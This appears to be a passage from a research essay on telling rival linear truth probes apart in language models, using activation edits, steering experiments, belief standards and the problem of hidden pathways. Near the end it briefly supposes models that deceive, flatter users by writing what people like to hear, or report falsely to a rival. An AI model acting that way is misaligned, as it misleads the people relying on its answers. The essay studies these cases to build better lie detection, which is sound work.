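where δ is the accepted chance of choosing wrongly and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. Suppose two probes disagree on 10% of statements and one of them is right every time they do, so Δ = 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 877 random labels. If we label only statements on which they disagree, Δ rises to 1 and 9 labels are enough. The formula is cautious, and error-free labels would settle this case with one, but it shows how much labelling effort a good supply of splits can save.

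The same training could produce rival truth probes. It would find their disagreements in a collection of ordinary, unlabelled text, so there would be no edited activation to turn back into text. But it works only if the collection contains cases where the features predict different labels, such as, for images, a car next to the digit one.

### When a correct label picks the wrong probe

All these counts assume that one of the probes is right on every split, but an artefact can break this assumption. Suppose each activation has three numbers that encode whether a claim is true, whether most people believe it, and how odd its wording is. Probe A has weights (0, 1, 0), so it tracks popular belief. Probe B has weights (1, 0, −1), so it tracks truth on ordinary text, where the third number is 0, but odd wording lowers its score.

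| Text | Activation | Score from A | Score from B | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | (1, 1, 0) | 1, true | 1, true | True |
| "The colour red makes bulls angry" | (−1, 1, 0) | 1, true | −1, false | False |
| A string of odd tokens, then "Paris is in France" | (1, 1, 3) | 1, true | −2, false | True |

The popular myth about bulls shows that B is the probe we want. But a search for splits might find only the odd text in the last row, whose correct label matches A. If labels are right 90% of the time, we now favour A, the wrong probe, by 9 to 1. A second text with the same odd tokens raises the odds to 81 to 1.

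Better labels wouldn't prevent this, because the label was right. We have to check what caused the disagreement. The odd text's activation is unusual, so the distance measures can flag it even though a real text produced it. We can also rewrite the claim in plain words and run the probes again. If they now agree, the wording caused the split, and the odd text's label shouldn't count towards choosing a probe for ordinary use. We can also put the same odd tokens before several true and false statements. If B classifies them all as false, its output there depends on the tokens and not on the claims.

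## What can a state that no input produces say about a model's beliefs?

If two probes classify an edited activation in opposite ways, we learn how the probes differ. To learn anything about the model, we have to continue its forward pass from that activation and see what it does. Inferring what the model believes about a real statement from that behavior requires several more assumptions, some of which need evidence from real text.

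### Standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal feature of a model as a belief. A feature can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the answers we decode from the feature are mostly right on questions we expect the model to know. *Coherence* means that the answers are logically consistent and don't change when we reword a claim. If the feature marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also give consistent answers on compound claims. *Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works across subjects. A direction that points towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for numbers would fail this standard. *Use* means that the model relies on the feature, as one relies on a belief, to work out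 what to write.

We can check accuracy, coherence and uniformity just by reading activations, but features other than truth can also pass these checks. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "true and believed by most Westerners", which matches truth on nearly any dataset that people can label. In their earlier tests, probes that were right more than 80% of the time on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but removing every other property that happens to match truth is much harder.

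The use standard might separate rival probes where the other standards can't, because a model could contain two features that match truth on our data and rely on only one of them. To test this, we have to change a feature and watch the output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a prompt about going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switched from recommending the umbrella to the newspaper, that would be evidence that it was using the feature as a belief.

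The difficulty is that a belief doesn't determine what a model writes. If we change a model's internal representation of "People" from plural to singular, we know the next word should change from "are" to "is". But a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would use the same true belief to write opposite things.

### Three claims about an edited activation

Let h* be an activation that we have edited until probe A classifies it as true and probe B as false. People might make three different claims about it:

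| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | A and B give opposite answers at h* | The two probes' weights and constants |
| Computation | Starting from h*, the model answers as B does | Running the later layers on h* |
| Belief | The model believes that Paris is in France | Evidence about the activations that the real sentence produces, and how the model uses them |

Reading both probes at h* supports only the claim about geometry. For linear probes at the edited layer, the points where they diverge don't depend on the model.

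Continuing the forward pass from an edited activation gives evidence about the model's computation, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose we start from a true statement, lower only B's score until B classifies the statement as false, and then ask the model whether it is true. An answer of "true" matches A's classification, but the model would also give that answer if the edit had no effect on the later layers.

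We therefore need a second edit that lowers only A's score. If this changes the model's answer and the edit to B's score doesn't, the output follows A. If neither edit changes the answer, we have learned nothing about which probe the output follows. If both edits change it, the model may use both features, or each edit may be affecting the output directly.

### Probes can read what a model ignores

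The case where neither edit has an effect may be common. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number from activations, and showed that the most accurate ones can point along directions that the model hardly uses. If we describe activations by their principal components, a linear probe gives each component the weight

w = c/(σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Take a component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without the penalty, their weights are 0.4 and 10, so the component that hardly varies dominates the probe's direction. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.39 and 0.01.

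Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. They took the activation for one person and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction for birth year, the decade it predicts should move towards the other person's. With no penalty, the probe had the lowest prediction error, but the swap left the error in the predicted decade unchanged at 13.7. With a well-chosen penalty, that error fell to 7.1. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the directions along which such swaps work best, reached 6.4.

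Overfitting may explain part of the unpenalized probe's accuracy, since the researchers measured it on the same 8,000 prompts they used to fit the probe, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. But they found the same pattern in a toy model where the data included every possible input, so overfitting can't be the only cause.

These were not truth probes, but if two truth probes differ mainly in directions along which activations vary little, editing activations along w_A − w_B could make the probes disagree strongly without changing the model's behavior.

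### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test of whether models use a truth direction. To find where to intervene, they took a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and a true version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time. Three groups of activations affected the model's answer: those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They chose the group at the end of the statement because they hypothesized that it stores whether the statement is true.

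The prompt for the main experiment contained two statements about Spanish words, labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one. Let D be the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. The effect of adding a truth direction to false statements is

(D_edited − D_false)/(D_true − D_false)

where D_false and D_true are averages over unedited false and true statements. For example, if D averages −0.6 on false statements, 0.8 on true ones and 0.59 on edited false ones, the effect is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. The researchers also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the effect in the same way.

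This table gives the results for the two difference-of-means directions described earlier, one from cities and their negations and one from likely and unlikely text.

| Model | Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | Cities and negations | 0.81 | 0.95 |
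| Llama 2 70B | Likely and unlikely text | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction is nearly as good as the truth direction at making false statements seem true, but much worse at making true statements seem false. Likelihood therefore doesn't fully explain the truth direction's effect. A direction fitted to statements about cities also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is some evidence of uniformity as well as use.

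However, a more accurate probe didn't always find a direction that the model used more. In the 13B model, a direction from statements that one number is larger than another had an effect of 0.71. Adding statements with "smaller than" made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark didn't expect this and have no explanation for it. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, which is necessary for comparing a truth probe with a popular-belief probe.

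Later experiments gave mixed results. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along difference-of-means truth directions switched the model's true-or-false label in almost all cases, except in Qwen. This result is for the layer and strength that switched the most labels, so it shows the largest effect found rather than a typical one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing activations along a direction that predicts correctness changed only a few answers, and the effect depended on the size of the push, not its sign. If pushes towards "correct" and "incorrect" have the same effect, the model isn't using the direction as a signal of correctness.

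Ying and colleagues compared truth directions that work on many kinds of statement with directions specific to one kind. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted activations at layer 15 and measured the change in the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. Specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%.

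These effects are small, and they were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely rather than the right one more likely. Ying and colleagues say the interventions change the model's confidence but not, reliably, its answers. They suggest the general direction may have failed because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions didn't involve. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which fits this explanation. The general direction did better on uniformity than the specific ones but worse on use than most of them. If that happens often, there may be no single feature that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

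### Ruling out general disturbance

A large enough edit can change a model's answers simply by disrupting the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along a probe's direction always reversed answers more often than steering at right angles to it, but the latter still reversed them often enough to matter. So we should compare each edit with others of the same size in unrelated directions.

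*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a control on the output side. It measures how much an edit changes the probability of the correct answer and subtracts the change for random tokens. Suppose switching from a negative push along a direction to a positive one raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.8 and that of random tokens by 0.6. Only the remaining 0.2 is evidence that the direction affects truth in particular.

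Cho and colleagues point out that steering shows that a direction can affect the output, while erasing the direction shows whether the model needs it. Neither shows how many directions are involved, so they used DAS with between 1 and 32 dimensions and found that the effect peaked at five or fewer. So even if the output follows one probe's direction, a few other directions may also affect it.

### Changing an answer or changing a state

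Even a well-controlled edit might push the model towards an answer without changing the information it uses to work out the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a test to distinguish these two effects. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit. They edited the activation at this bit's token to encode the opposite value, without changing the token itself.

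Suppose the edit changes the bit from 0 to 1. A model that works from the edited value should then write 0 if the next move reverses the bit and 1 if the move leaves it alone. An edit that merely pushed the output towards 1 would produce the correct output only in the second case.

The main model applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. With the edit kept in place, changing the next move tended to change the answer to match. This is strong evidence that the edit changed what the model computes from.

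An ordinary steering vector can produce the right behaviour without recreating the state that normally causes it. Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards putting verbs in the past tense and a Llama model towards translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference in activations between prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and prompts that didn't. When shrunk to that typical length, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer. Copying those activations at just one layer was about as ineffective as using the shrunken vectors. The researchers tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there.

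The experiments on truth directions mostly measured whether the model labelled a statement as true. A more relevant test would edit a single claim and then ask several questions that depend on it in different ways. If we make "Paris is in France" look false to the model, does it also change its answer about which country's laws apply in Paris? A change only in the true-or-false label would suggest that we had changed an answer rather than a belief. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the model has other ways to recall where Paris is.

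*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers another positive example, though it uses "belief" in a different sense, to mean probabilities over the hidden states of a process that generates the text. Replacing the part of Qwen3.5-9B's activations that represents these probabilities moved the model's predictions towards those that the new probabilities imply, and a random replacement didn't. This shows that a model can compute from probabilities that we insert, but not that it has a comparable feature for whether a statement is true.

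### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Grant, Han and colleagues argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that experiments like these can mislead, because an edited activation may set off computations that never happen on real text.

We can easily leave the natural states by accident. Suppose they fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including difference-of-means edits and DAS, also moved states away from the natural ones.

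To show why this matters, they built a small network that answers "yes" or "no". An activation h has four numbers, and the next layer has three units:

ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The rows of the matrix W are (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and b = (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The score is the sum of the three units, and the network outputs "yes" if the score is positive.

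There are two natural "yes" activations, with an average of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and two natural "no" activations, with an average of (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The difference of means is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to each "no" activation gives the last two rows of this table:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural "yes" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
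| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural "yes" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), natural "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), natural "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), edited from (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), edited from (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "yes", but that alone doesn't show how the network recognizes "yes" on natural activations. The edit to (0, 0, 1, 0) works only through unit 3, which is a hidden pathway because it is inactive on all the natural activations. The edit to (0, 0, 1, 1) works through unit 1, which one of the natural "yes" activations also uses.

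The second edit isn't entirely natural either. The fourth number contributes 0.25 to unit 1, and without it the unit would be inactive. Among the natural activations, the fourth number is above zero only in a "no". So if we checked only which units were active, this edit would pass, even though an unnatural combination of numbers activates the unit.

Grant and colleagues also suggest projecting edited activations back onto the region between the natural "yes" activations. Both edits then land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0 and the network no longer answers "yes". Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the "yes" came from leaving the natural region. But this point is the average of the two natural "yes" activations, so averaging them is enough to lose the "yes", even without an edit. A projection can therefore erase an effect without showing that it came from a hidden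 pathway.

An edit can also have consequences that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer and a number v that represents the context. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the network gives the third answer once v exceeds 0.75, whereas no natural activation produces that answer until v exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only small values of v would conclude that the edit did nothing except change "no" to "yes".

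### How common are hidden pathways?

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested this in real language models by planting pathways that stay inactive on all the test prompts. Switching the pathways off shows which edits depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she".

In that task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded normally. Using distance to the nearest natural activation to detect the planted-pathway edits gave an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. So an edit can look natural at the layer where we make it and still succeed through the wrong pathway.

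Optimization made the problem worse. When the researchers planted pathways that drive individual units outside their normal range and then ran DAS, between 81% and 100% of the successful edits in the pronoun task worked mostly through those pathways. Activation-space searches also use optimization, so they too will exploit any route that raises their objective.

A test of later layers did better. It reruns the model after the edit but keeps every later unit within its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. If the edit's effect disappears, that effect probably depended on abnormal activity. On models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard methods. But it flagged about 30% of successes in one Qwen task when the researchers barred DAS from the direction it had found before and from the main directions of variation.

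The low figure is only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was abnormal. A variant that compares combinations of values did better in some models and tasks, but not all.

### Why an unnatural state can still be informative

Grant and colleagues count an edit as harmless to claims about the network's overall behaviour if it moves the activation only in directions that have no effect on the later layers. In the four-number network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to the activation changes none of the three units, because its dot product with each row of W is zero. The edited activation is far from any natural one, but the network behaves exactly as before.

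This kind of harmlessness offers little reassurance when a search is trying to make probes disagree. A probe that reads the first of the four numbers would change its score by 2, and could change its answer, while the network's output stayed the same. The edit would show that the probe responds to something the network ignores, which is evidence against the probe by the standard of use but not evidence for its rival.

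Whether an edit is harmful also depends on what we are claiming. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still show that adding a direction can make a model call false statements true, because the model did call them true, but it can't show that the model normally recognizes truth in this way.

Sometimes an unnatural state is the only way to separate two explanations. Suppose two features always rise and fall together on natural text. We can't tell which one the later layers use without changing one and leaving the other alone, which creates a combination that natural text never produces. In a similar experiment by Shih and colleagues, the token for the bit showed one value while the activation encoded the other, and the model's answers mostly matched the activation. Although the state was unnatural, the response matched what the rules of the task predicted for several different moves,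 a pattern that a hidden pathway would be unlikely to produce by accident.

Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their edits move activations and test the edits in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows this advice. Its edits were 6% to 13% as large as the natural spread between prompts in early layers and at most 60% as large in late layers.

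### Training edits to stay near natural states

Grant's team also tested a way to keep edits closer to natural activations, called the *counterfactual latent loss*. Suppose an edit should produce an activation that represents a particular combination of properties. We collect natural activations that have this combination and average them to get a target, t. For an edited activation ĥ, the loss is

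½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

where cos is the cosine similarity. If ĥ = (1, 1) and t = (1, 0), the loss is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. If they are equal, it is −0.5, the lowest possible value. During training, DAS minimizes this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, together with its usual loss for producing the wrong output.

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving the loss a small weight brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the edits. On synthetic data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues then replaced the usual loss with a modified version, which applies the loss separately to the part of the activation that represents each property. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, roughly the least average distance that points have to travel to turn one set into the other. This distance was 0.032 with the usual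 loss and 0.007 with the modified one, while accuracy was 99.7% and 99.9%. The modified loss also gave better results when they applied the edits to classes outside the training set.

The researchers stress that smaller deviations don't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. They also give a four-number example in which the average of the two natural "yes" activations would be a reasonable target for the loss, but the network doesn't answer "yes" at that average.

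Finding the target is also a problem for rival truth probes. If A tracks popular belief and B tracks truth, the target for making them disagree would be an average over texts that are popular but false, or true but unpopular. If we had such texts, we could run both probes on them and wouldn't need the edit. The modified loss might avoid the need for such texts by taking the target for each property from different texts, but the model may never represent the resulting combination.

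### From an edited state to a real statement

Suppose that both edits described earlier show that the model's output follows B and not A. We want to conclude that B shows what the model believes about some real statement s. This requires at least four further premises:

1. The output follows B because the later layers use the property that B reads, and not because the edits opened a hidden pathway.
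2. The later layers use this property in the same way when the model runs on s without an edit.
3. B reads the property correctly on s.
4. The property is the truth as the model represents it, and not something that usually goes with truth, such as popular belief.

We can test the first premise by keeping later units within their natural ranges and by changing the questions that follow the edit. We can test the second by making small edits to the activation of s and checking whether the output responds as it did before. To support the third, we need evidence that B works on statements like s.

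The fourth is the hardest to support with edits alone. An edit shows that a direction affects the output, but not what the direction represents. To distinguish truth from popular belief, we need real statements on which the two differ and trusted labels for them. Any argument of this kind from an edited state to a belief therefore needs real text at some point.

If s is the statement we started from, the argument is also of little use, because A and B already agreed about s. It is more useful when A and B disagree about a real statement that nobody can label. Evidence from edits could then help us decide which probe to trust, although the edited states have no labels.

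Finding a text whose activation is close to h* would not let us avoid these premises, and an exact match is almost surely impossible. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering "true" at h* are −3, and moving the activation by a distance of 1 never changes them by more than 1 if everything else stays the same. The model would then answer "false" at every activation less than 3 away, under the same condition. But the later layers also use activations at other token positions, and another text would change those too, so the result may not apply to it. For this reason, Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can do. Even if the result did apply, we would learn the model's answer to the nearby text and not its belief.

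A model's answer can also agree with the wrong probe. Suppose a model represents both truth and popular belief, but training has taught it to write what people like to hear. Editing the popular-belief feature would change its answers, while editing the truth feature might not. The answers would then agree with the popular-belief probe, although anyone trying to detect lies would want the truth probe.

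Changing the model's reason for answering could help distinguish an edit to its belief from an edit to its output. Suppose that, in Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival, an edit changes what the model takes the secret bit to be from 0 to 1. Its truthful report to the ally should then change from 0 to 1, and its false report to the rival from 1 to 0. An edit that only pushes the model towards writing "1" would push both reports towards 1. Opposite changes would therefore be good evidence that the model uses the edited feature as a belief about the bit, even though no prompt produces the edited state.
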